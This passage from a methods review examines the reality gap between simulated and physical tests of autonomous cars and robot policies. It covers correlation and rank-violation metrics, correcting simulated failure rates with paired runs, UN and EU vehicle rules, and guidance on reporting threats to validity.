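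The three models ranked in the same order under corruptions in simulation and on the physical car, with DAVE-2 failing least and Epoch most. But the gap between these two models was 21 percentage points in simulation and only 6 on the car. With only three models, the two rankings would also match by chance one time in six.

Stocco and colleagues scored the severity of each run by how early the car left the road and whether it recovered. The simulated and physical runs had the same score in 58 per cent of the corrupted conditions, including those in which both cars completed the lap. The physical run was worse in 27 per cent and the simulated run in 15 per cent.

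The team ran each condition once per world, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. They also used separately trained networks, so a difference may come from the training instead of the simulator.

The study also suggests a way to choose which simulated tests to repeat on the physical car. The team measured how much each network's steering prediction varied when they randomly switched off some of its units, a common estimate of uncertainty. Of 86 conditions that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. Repeating only the 42 conditions with above-median uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

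### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical tests of a similar small car. They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end DAVE-2 network trained on about 180,000 camera images from one room and a simple modular stack that found obstacles with a depth sensor and a hand-written clustering method. Each system stayed the same in all four kinds of test, which removes the training confound in *Mind the Gap!*.

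In an easy scenario, with obstacles on straight stretches, both systems passed all five runs in every kind of test. The table shows failures in a harder layout, with obstacles on and just after a bend, and in an unfamiliar room:

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
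| Modular, harder layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Including the easy scenario, 5 of 29 simulated runs and 7 of 29 physical runs failed. The totals are fairly similar, but whenever a system failed a scenario in one setting, it passed every run of that scenario in the other.

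To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. Its failures in physical tests fell from 4 of 8 to none, so the problem was in sensing. The end-to-end network can't be split this way, but other tests also point to sensing. The network failed with a physical car and simulated images but passed when the same car used its own camera. It wasn't trained on simulator images, so its simulated failures may show only that the images were unfamiliar.

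Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to learn before choosing how to train. Training one network in the simulator and another on the physical system tests whether a method behaves similarly in both. Running the same network in both tests whether the simulator predicts what that network will do on the physical system.

The actuation tests found large errors as well. When the team replayed identical commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the physical car's 1.79 metres. Right turns were only 0.16 metres too tight, so the team suspects that whoever calibrated the twin used right turns. (The published figures for straight driving conflict. The simulated car supposedly covered 0.87 metres more in the same three seconds, at an average speed 0.43 metres per second lower.)

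Mixed reality reproduced the failure count in every row of the table, but this was easier because most of each image came from the physical camera and only the obstacles were virtual. The groups are also small. For the modular system in the harder layout, Fisher's test comparing 0 failures out of 8 with 4 out of 8 gives p = 0.08. The team notes that the simple tracks and basic graphics may have enlarged the gap, and that a full-size car has suspension and weight effects that a small one lacks.

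### Correlation and rank violation

Robotics studies often summarise the agreement between simulation and reality in one number. Suppose researchers test n policies in both settings. Policy i succeeds at rate xᵢ on the physical system and yᵢ in simulation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) follow a rising straight line:

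r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)/√(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line.

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

Mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each pair of policies, let vᵢⱼ be |xᵢ − xⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order and 0 if it does not. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages over the policies:

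MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Suppose three policies P, Q and R give these results:

| Policy | Physical success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.0833/√(0.1267 × 0.0867), or about 0.80. The simulator ranks P and Q in the wrong order, so two ranks are off by one and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. P and Q each have a worst violation of 0.2 and R has none, so the mean maximum rank violation is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

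Despite the correlation of 0.80, a team that trusted this simulator would deploy Q and lose 20 percentage points in success rate. If the purpose is to choose one policy, researchers should also report how much worse the policy chosen in simulation performs than the best policy on the physical system.

Pearson correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated rates match the physical ones. Simulated rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 would give a correlation of 1, although each is half the physical rate.

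The choice of policies also affects these metrics. If the researchers add a broken fourth policy that never succeeds in simulation or on the physical system, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and the mean maximum rank violation falls to 0.10, even though Q still ranks first in the simulator.

### Nine tasks and five robot policies

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulation benchmarks with a physical robot arm. It tested five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tasks, including picking up objects and opening and closing things. The researchers varied the visual conditions, the object layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects themselves. They made 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical runs.

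These are the Spearman correlations between each benchmark's ranking of the five policies and the physical ranking:

| Benchmark | Visual conditions | Layout | Wording | New objects | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

REALM has the highest mean, but it leads VLA-Arena only because of the results under changed visual conditions. Without them, VLA-Arena would average 0.77 and REALM 0.73. The policy π0.5 performed best in both benchmarks under all four kinds of change, and on the physical robot under three of them.

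Five policies are too few to establish a ranking correlation. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order. A simulator that ranked policies at random would match or exceed REALM's mean correlation in about 12 per cent of single comparisons. Averaging over four kinds of change helps less than it seems to, because the same five policies appear in each.

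The physical ranking is also uncertain, because the researchers made only five physical runs per policy, task and kind of change. If one policy has a true success rate of 60 per cent on a task and another has 40 per cent, the worse policy will do at least as well in five runs each about 37 per cent of the time. The rankings average over nine tasks, or about 45 runs per policy. If all the tasks were about equally hard, a policy with a true success rate 10 percentage points lower than another's would still match or beat it roughly one time in five. Some of the disagreement with the simulators may therefore be noise in the physical results.

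The study also addresses the third claim, that policies fail for the same reasons. For each policy, the researchers scaled the damage done by each kind of change:

I = (highest success − success under this change)/(highest success − lowest success)

The measure I is 0 for the least damaging change and 1 for the most damaging. On the physical robot, new objects averaged 1.00, layout 0.68, wording 0.24 and visual conditions 0.01. REALM gave the same order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, layout was the most damaging, at 1.00, and new objects averaged only 0.30. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena could have worked on layouts when the policy's main weakness was unfamiliar objects. The scaling can exaggerate small differences, though, because the values run from 0 to 1 even if a policy's success rate varies only between 50 and 52 per cent.

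Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a small number of demonstrations recorded in REALM. The mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the mean maximum rank violation fell from 0.030 to 0.015. They tried 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task, and 10 worked best. With 20, the pattern of damage matched the physical robot less well than with no fine-tuning.

Choosing whichever of several amounts best agrees with the physical results tends to overstate that agreement, so the 0.875 needs checking on new policies or tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the policy being tested, so if a team deploys the original policy, the fine-tuned policy's simulated score does not measure the deployed system.

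### Correcting a simulated rate with paired runs

Instead of asking whether a simulator is good enough, researchers can use a few physical runs to correct its estimate. Suppose A fails in 10 per cent of 2,000 simulated scenarios. The researchers draw another 100 scenarios from the same source and run each one both in the simulator and on a test track:

| | Passed in simulation | Failed in simulation |
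|---|---|---|
| Passed on the track | 85 | 1 |
| Failed on the track | 6 | 8 |

In these pairs, A failed 14 times on the track and 9 times in simulation, so the simulated failure rate was 5 percentage points too low. Adding 5 points to the 10 per cent from the large simulated sample gives a corrected estimate of 15 per cent. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions.

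The general formula is

θ̂ = ȳₙ − λ(s̄ₙ − s̄_N)

Here ȳₙ is the physical failure rate in the n paired scenarios, s̄ₙ is the simulated rate in the same scenarios, and s̄_N is the simulated rate in the N other scenarios. The formula gives the 15 per cent above when λ = 1, and 14 per cent when λ = 0, because the simulated rates then drop out.

The standard error with λ = 1 is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 100 track runs alone. Getting the same precision without the simulator would take about 167 track runs. A's simulated failure rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of only 0.7 points, but that reflects only the uncertainty about its failure rate in the simulator.

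Using λ = 1 can make the estimate worse. If simulated and physical failures were unrelated, the standard error would rise to about 4.5 points. The method of control variates, a much older technique for reducing noise in simulations, avoids this by choosing the λ that minimises the variance. When N is much larger than n, this λ is the covariance of the simulated and physical outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − r² times what the physical runs alone would give, where r is the correlation between the paired outcomes. In the example r is 0.68, which removes nearly half the variance, whereas a correlation of 0.3 would remove only 9 per cent.

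This r measures agreement across scenarios for one model, whereas the robotics studies measure agreement across policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without helping to predict which scenarios A will fail.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The paired scenarios are a random sample from the same source as the simulated ones. If the track team leaves out everything too dangerous to stage, the correction applies only to the safer scenarios.
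- The software, the simulator settings and the definition of failure are the same throughout.
- The runs are independent. Ten track runs on one wet morning may share an error that ten separate days would average out.
- Failures are common enough to appear in the paired runs. If A fails once in 10,000 scenarios, 100 track runs will almost certainly contain no failures and can't correct the estimate.

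*Mind the Gap!* selects physical tests by the network's uncertainty, which violates the first assumption. Selecting tests this way is good for finding failures, but a team that wants a corrected rate needs a separate random sample.

To compare A with B, researchers can apply the same formula to the difference between the two models' outcomes in each scenario.

### How large the gap is across scenarios

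An average correction can hide a few scenarios in which the simulator is badly wrong. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how the gap varies between scenarios, without assuming anything about how the simulator works. For failure rates, their method has four steps:

1. Draw scenarios at random and run each one several times physically and in simulation.
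2. For each scenario, calculate a confidence interval for the physical failure rate.
3. Find the largest difference between the simulated rate and any value in that interval.
4. Sort these differences and read off a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile, with a small adjustment for the intervals' confidence level.

Suppose A fails in 2 of 10 track runs of one scenario and in 10 per cent of its simulated runs. The exact 95 per cent interval for the physical failure rate is 2.5 to 55.6 per cent, so the largest difference between the simulated rate and a physical rate in that interval is about 46 percentage points. The method is pessimistic by design when there are few physical runs, and more runs per scenario reduce this difference.

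One physical run per scenario is not enough. If the system fails in 50 of 100 scenarios, each run once, the experimenter cannot tell whether it has a 50 per cent chance of failing in every scenario or always fails in half of them and never in the others.

Lin and colleagues prove a guarantee for new scenarios, but it is weak at the sample sizes usually possible in physical tests. With 100 scenarios and 95 per cent confidence throughout, a bound meant to cover the gap in 90 per cent of new scenarios is guaranteed to cover it in only about 30 per cent. Raising the guarantee to 80 per cent takes nearly 5,000 scenarios. The bound may do much better in practice. The guarantee also assumes independent scenarios and fixed simulator settings. They demonstrated the method on language models that imitate human survey answers, where large samples are available, so its usefulness for vehicles still needs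 testing.

### Learned world simulators

Learned simulators, also called world simulators or world models, get their physics from recordings, so nobody has to model a rope or a pile of small objects by hand. But their errors can accumulate, because each image they generate becomes an input for the next.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each task on about 600 recorded episodes, which took one person around six hours to collect. They then ran four kinds of policy, including partly trained versions, on four tasks. Each policy started from the same 20 positions per task in the learned simulator and on the physical robot. Simulated and physical scores correlated strongly and positively on all four tasks, though on three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator.

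The partly trained versions make a high correlation easier to get, as the broken fourth policy did in the example with P, Q and R. Telling a half-trained policy from a finished one is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it is easier than ranking four good policies. Wang and colleagues also took the starting positions from the simulator's training distribution, so the study doesn't show how well the simulator works for unfamiliar positions.

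Unfamiliar actions are a particular concern in safety tests. Suppose a policy closes its gripper just beside a mug. If the gripper nearly always held the mug after closing in the recordings, the network may show the mug in the gripper, turning a failure into a success. Such errors could explain the slightly high scores, although the study doesn't establish their cause. Such a simulator outputs only images, so an oracle that needs the mug's position has to infer it from those images and would count the false grasp as a success.

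Researchers can look for this fault with known-answer tests. They can record near misses, drops and collisions on the physical robot, replay the same commands in the learned simulator, and count how often it reproduces the failure. They should keep these recordings out of the simulator's training data.

A hybrid approach uses learned models to build the scene and a conventional physics engine to run it. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from a single video. Over seven tasks and five policies, it reports a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 with physical results and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.018. These results are strong, but a single correlation of 0.911 from five policies has a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.15 to 0.99. The developers made the measurements themselves, so an independent test on other scenes would be valuable.

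*SimFoundry* uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. A full carton and an empty one can look identical on video, so the simulated robot might lift a carton that the physical robot would drop. Weighing a few objects would be an easy way to check the mass estimates.

### What vehicle rules require

Manufacturers who use simulation to get a vehicle approved must show that the simulator is credible. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals.

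The rules were not yet fully in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft of No. 185 on 28 July. The draft will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also says the new rules take effect in January 2027. In *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the secretary of the UN working party told Xinhua that major markets including the EU, China, Japan and the United States had endorsed the regulation.

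The proposed Global Technical Regulation would require virtual, track and real-world testing, according to a summary, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, a documented safety case and a way to monitor vehicles after they go on sale. Simulation can therefore supply part of the evidence but can't replace physical tests.

Earlier UN guidelines already asked manufacturers for evidence that their virtual toolchain, meaning the simulator and everything connected to it, is credible. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, turned this into a requirement for approval. As adopted, it lists five properties to assess:

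- Capability: what the toolchain can model, and the risks of relying on it
- Accuracy: how well it reproduces physical data
- Correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- Usability: what training and experience its users need
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits this driving system and the conditions in which the system will operate

The manufacturer defines the measures of agreement and the level each must reach, then shows that the toolchain reaches those levels. Anyone preparing an application should check for later amendments to the 2022 text.

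Letting the manufacturer choose the measures makes sense, because a parking system and a motorway system need different kinds of accuracy. But it also lets the manufacturer choose an easy test, such as the correlation between simulated and real steering angles. In *Mind the Gap!*, the steering angles agreed even though the cars' positions did not. An assessor should ask which claim the measure supports. If the safety case relies on a failure rate, evidence that the simulator ranks software versions correctly is not enough.

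Collecting the physical evidence is also difficult. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports on a project that compared simulations with track tests of a Volvo XC90. Participants had trouble matching the timestamps of simulated and physical data, and sensor faults left some test cases incomplete. Some sensor models were black boxes because suppliers did not want to reveal their products' limitations. One participant said that the small number of runs per scenario made it hard to draw statistically significant conclusions. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad also found no universally accepted standard for developing or evaluating virtual toolchains, so manufacturers can call their simulators validated after very different tests.

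## Writing and reviewing the account of threats

Readers can judge a study's checks only if the researchers report them. Papers on simulated driving often report them in a short section near the end, headed "Threats to validity".

### What threats sections contain

*Threats to Validity in Software Engineering Research* (Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues, 2023) argued that many authors write the threats section out of duty. They go briefly through every standard threat, relevant or not, and leave little room for the ones that matter. They also often consider threats only when writing up the study, and by then it may be too late. For example, if a team didn't save the position of every simulated car, nobody can later rescore the runs with a better collision detector. The position paper drew on experience as authors, reviewers and editors, and gave no counts.

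Four of its five authors then did the counting. Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, examined the 91 papers that won a distinguished-paper award at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference, from 2014 to 2023:

| What the paper did | Papers (of 91) |
|---|---|
| Discussed threats in depth | 20 |
| Discussed them only in general terms | 51 |
| Did not discuss them | 20 |
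| Described steps taken against threats | 35 |
| Discussed threats when describing the study design | 8 |
| Named conclusion validity | 4 |
| Discussed a trade-off between threats | 2 |

The team found no improvement over the decade. Award-winning papers aren't a random sample, and the team was testing its own earlier claims. After practising together on three papers, each member classified about a quarter of the set, so each judgement of depth usually came from a single person, although the team discussed borderline cases. The eight papers are also an imperfect measure of planning, because researchers can plan for a threat and mention it only at the end.

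Some papers list threats under the wrong kind of validity. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) split the passages on construct validity from 83 journal articles on experiments with human participants into 310 segments. Only 27 per cent of the segments described a threat to construct validity, and 33 articles had no such segment. More of the segments were about internal validity. Twenty-four of the 36 articles that defined construct validity didn't follow their own definition.

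Sjøberg and Bergersen used a narrow definition, and a broader one would make more of the segments relevant. The proportions may also differ in simulator studies, which seldom have participants. Their advice to name both the threat and the construct still applies. Instead of "Our metric may be inaccurate", which gives a reader nothing to check, researchers can write "The collision count may miss dangerous driving in which nobody is hit".

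Researchers also leave out threats from newer tools. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 research tasks for which software-engineering researchers had used a large language model. For 39 of them, the papers mentioned no threat from the model. Simulator studies use such models too, for example to write crash scenarios. If researchers also use a language model to classify which collisions were avoidable, its errors enter the results, so the paper should report how often the model's labels differed from those of human reviewers.

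### Tight control or wider reach

Tight control makes it easier to tell whether the models caused a difference in collisions, but the result then applies to fewer situations. Reviewers disagree about which matters more.

Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015), in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 79 reviewers and editors. Of these, 51 per cent prioritised external validity, 20 per cent prioritised internal validity and 29 per cent wanted a balance. Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the survey with 68 people and analysed 790 written answers. Respondents still favoured external validity, and the changes in preference weren't statistically significant. But with samples this small, the comparison would probably have missed a shift of less than about 23 percentage points.

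The main example in both surveys was a study of which programming constructs are easier to understand. Researchers could build an artificial language in which only the construct differs, or compare real languages that differ in many other ways.

Respondents who put internal validity first argued that without control, nobody can tell what the study has measured. If B does worse than A but runs on a slower computer, testing both in ten more towns won't show whether the computer caused the difference.

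Respondents who put external validity first argued that an artificial setting may be too far from reality to be useful, especially to industry. A city that wants to run driverless shuttles in the rain learns little from 100 dry-weather scenarios, however well controlled. Mailach and colleagues point out that many respondents confused how widely a result applies with how realistic the test is. A test on the shuttle's actual route is realistic, but its result may not hold in another city.

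Several respondents recommended a series of studies, starting with a tightly controlled one and then widening the conditions. For A and B, the first study could use one simulator and identical computers, and later ones could add more towns, more weather conditions and a second simulator. This seems the best plan when there is money for both the controlled and the wider studies, but the wider work may never appear. Respondents valued replications but said they were hard to publish. The paper on the controlled study therefore has to state how narrowly its results apply.

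The conflict is milder in a simulator than in the programming example. A programmer who has solved a task in one language can't approach it as a new task in another, but A and B can both drive the same scenarios in five towns, so the variety doesn't confound the comparison. However, spreading 100 scenarios over five towns leaves only 20 per town, too few for a useful comparison within each. Control suffers when the wider setting affects the models differently, for instance if the second simulator has no laser scanner and only B needs one.

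If the budget allows only one small study, its priority should depend on the claim being tested. A study of whether a new network design reduces collisions should prioritize experimental control, while a study of whether system A suits a particular city should prioritize representing that city's weather and traffic.

### Six parts of a useful statement

*Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) advises authors to report the threats that remain and how likely they are to affect the results, as well as the threats they dealt with. It also suggests presenting some threats as deliberate trade-offs. For each important threat, readers need six pieces of information:

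1. The inference at risk, meaning the conclusion that would be wrong.
2. The mechanism by which the threat would make it wrong in this study.
3. The direction in which the threat would push the result.
4. The size of the effect, measured if possible and otherwise bounded.
5. The check that the researchers made, and what they found.
6. What remains unresolved.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose real failures, from false alarms, when it reports failures that don't occur in reality. The direction of the error matters because a false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road.

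A bound is often easy to calculate when a measurement is impossible. Suppose 5 of B's 100 recordings are corrupt and the other 95 contain 16 collisions. B's true count is then between 16 and 21, so A, with 10 collisions, has fewer regardless of what happened in the corrupt recordings.

*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) covers about half of the list. The inference at risk is that the platform detects safety problems in small drones. The paper states its assumption that the physics engine is accurate, and adds that simulation will miss some real faults if the engine differs considerably from the drone. This gives the threat's mechanism and direction. To supply the rest, researchers could fly a random sample of the simulated missions with a physical drone, count the faults that appeared only outdoors, and list the conditions,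 such as strong wind, in which they couldn't fly.

### What stock sentences leave unproved

**"We used a high-fidelity simulator."** Birchler and colleagues answered doubts about realism partly by using BeamNG, which they describe as highly accurate in safety-critical scenarios. BeamNG's soft-body physics may well make crashes more realistic, but it doesn't show that the camera images or traffic are realistic. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, thought fidelity depends on what the simulator is used for. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. A better sentence would name the property the conclusion relies on and give the simulator's error, for example that the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 13.6 metres and the real one in 14.

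Testing more systems doesn't address this threat either. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) acknowledges that CARLA can't fully reproduce real sensor noise, and cites as mitigation that its results held across different roads and driving systems. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one road or system, but any error in CARLA's sensor noise may affect all of those tests.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* uses ten repetitions and statistical tests to account for the randomness of its search, which is the right remedy for that threat. But repetition doesn't remove an error that every run shares. In the MORLOT study, all 30 random testing sessions probably ran without the collision sensor. Birchler and colleagues list their 30 repetitions under external validity, although repeating an experiment under the same conditions can't show that its result holds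 under different ones. Authors should state what they repeated (runs, scenarios, training or searches) and which source of variation that covers.

Using a popular metric makes studies easier to compare, but its popularity doesn't show that it captures safety. Nguyen and colleagues justify counting collisions and measuring time to collision by their use in earlier work, and Sorokin and colleagues give a similar reason for the metrics in *SimFusion*. CARLA's driving score is also popular, but it can reward a car for ramming an obstacle. Humeniuk and colleagues give better evidence for their choices. They tuned their method of grouping failures on data whose groups they already knew, and chose their threshold for duplicates using scenarios selected as similar or dissimilar.

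**"We tested our code thoroughly."** *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* identifies a specific threat, that the software might fail to detect a collision between two vehicles. To address it, the paper reports thorough testing and provides a public replication package with the code and data needed to repeat the work. The package is valuable, since the fault in the MORLOT study came to light when other researchers worked with the original code. But readers can't tell from "thoroughly" whether anyone staged a collision and checked that the software recorded it.

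### An account for A and B

Suppose that the researchers first claimed that A is safer than B, and then made the checks described in earlier sections. Their account might read:

> Measuring safety by counting collisions threatens construct validity because the count favours a model that often stops for no reason, which avoids collisions but endangers the traffic behind. A stopped for no reason in 9 scenarios and B in 2, and a car that never moved, which we scored as a check, had only one collision. We therefore report needless stops alongside collisions, but neither number reflects how severe a collision was. A difference in computers threatened internal validity, since B ran on a slower one and its commands reached the car late. On A's computer, B's collisions fell from 16 to 11, so the computer explains about five of the original gap of six collisions between the models. Both recorders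 registered all ten collisions that we staged. Each model used its developers' published settings, which may suit one better than the other. As for conclusion validity, on the same computer both models collided in 3 scenarios, A alone in 7 and B alone in 8. Chance could have created this difference or hidden a larger one in either direction. The 95 per cent interval for B's collision rate minus A's is −6.6 to +8.6 percentage points. We ran 30 scenarios ten times with each model, and the verdict changed in two of them. We trained each model once, so the interval doesn't include differences between training runs. Our choice of scenarios threatens external validity because half were in fog, which makes up about 2 per cent of driving where the cars will operate. Fog accounted for 10 of B's 11 collisions and 2 of A's 10, so our mix favours A. Weighted by real frequency, the estimated collision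 rates are 15.8 per cent for A and 2.4 per cent for B, but B's figure rests mostly on one collision in clear weather. We used one simulated town and one simulator, and we don't know whether the results hold in others.

Given these threats, the results don't support the claim that A is safer. The needless stops, the slow computer and the amount of fog all favoured A, and on equal computers the overall difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

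The results do show a narrower pattern. When only one model collided, it was B in all eight foggy scenarios and A in all seven clear ones. The researchers noticed this after seeing the results, so they should test it on new scenarios before claiming that A is better in fog and B in clear weather. The abstract should drop the original claim, because keeping it there and mentioning the slow computer only on the last page would mislead most readers.

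Lago and colleagues ask reviewers not to penalize honest accounts of threats. A reviewer who rejects this paper for disclosing the slow computer favors teams that never compared their computers.

### Questions for reviewers

It makes sense to begin with faults that would undermine the rest of the experiment. For example, the number of runs hardly matters if the collision detector is broken.

1. What exactly does the paper claim? Compare the abstract with the systems, scenarios and places that the researchers tested.
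2. Does the measure capture the concept? Look for a definition of the concept and for scores on cases with a known answer, such as a car that never moves.
3. Did every condition have the same failure detector? Read the scoring code and the default settings, and look for logs of staged collisions.
4. What else differed between the conditions? Compare the configuration files, software versions, computers, response times and number of tuning runs.
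5. Are the failures real, and did the researchers leave out any runs? Watch a sample of recordings. Look for a dated exclusion rule and a list of the excluded runs for each system, with reasons.
6. Do identical runs give the same result? Look for saved paths and verdicts from repeated runs, made under the same computing load as the main study.
7. What did the researchers repeat, and how often? The results file should have one row per run, with the model, scenario and seeds, so that a reviewer can redo the statistical test.
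8. How large or small could the difference be? Look for an interval in collisions or percentage points, and for a plan that lists every comparison.
9. How did the researchers choose the scenarios? Look for the selection code, the number in each category and the source of any real-world frequencies.
10. What supports a claim about other simulators or the road? Look for a table of paired runs that shows passes and failures in both settings, including each kind of disagreement.
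11. Could the remaining threats explain the result together? Add up the sizes of those that push in the same direction, and compare the total with the reported effect.

Reviewers often have no package to inspect. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 188 of the 235 studies they examined reported no public code, data or other material, and one repository linked in a paper no longer opened. A reviewer can still ask for two small files, one with the results of every run and one with the full configuration of each condition. With these, the reviewer could answer most of questions 4 and 7 and spot any missing runs. For question 3, the reviewer should also ask for the scoring code and a log of one staged collision per condition.
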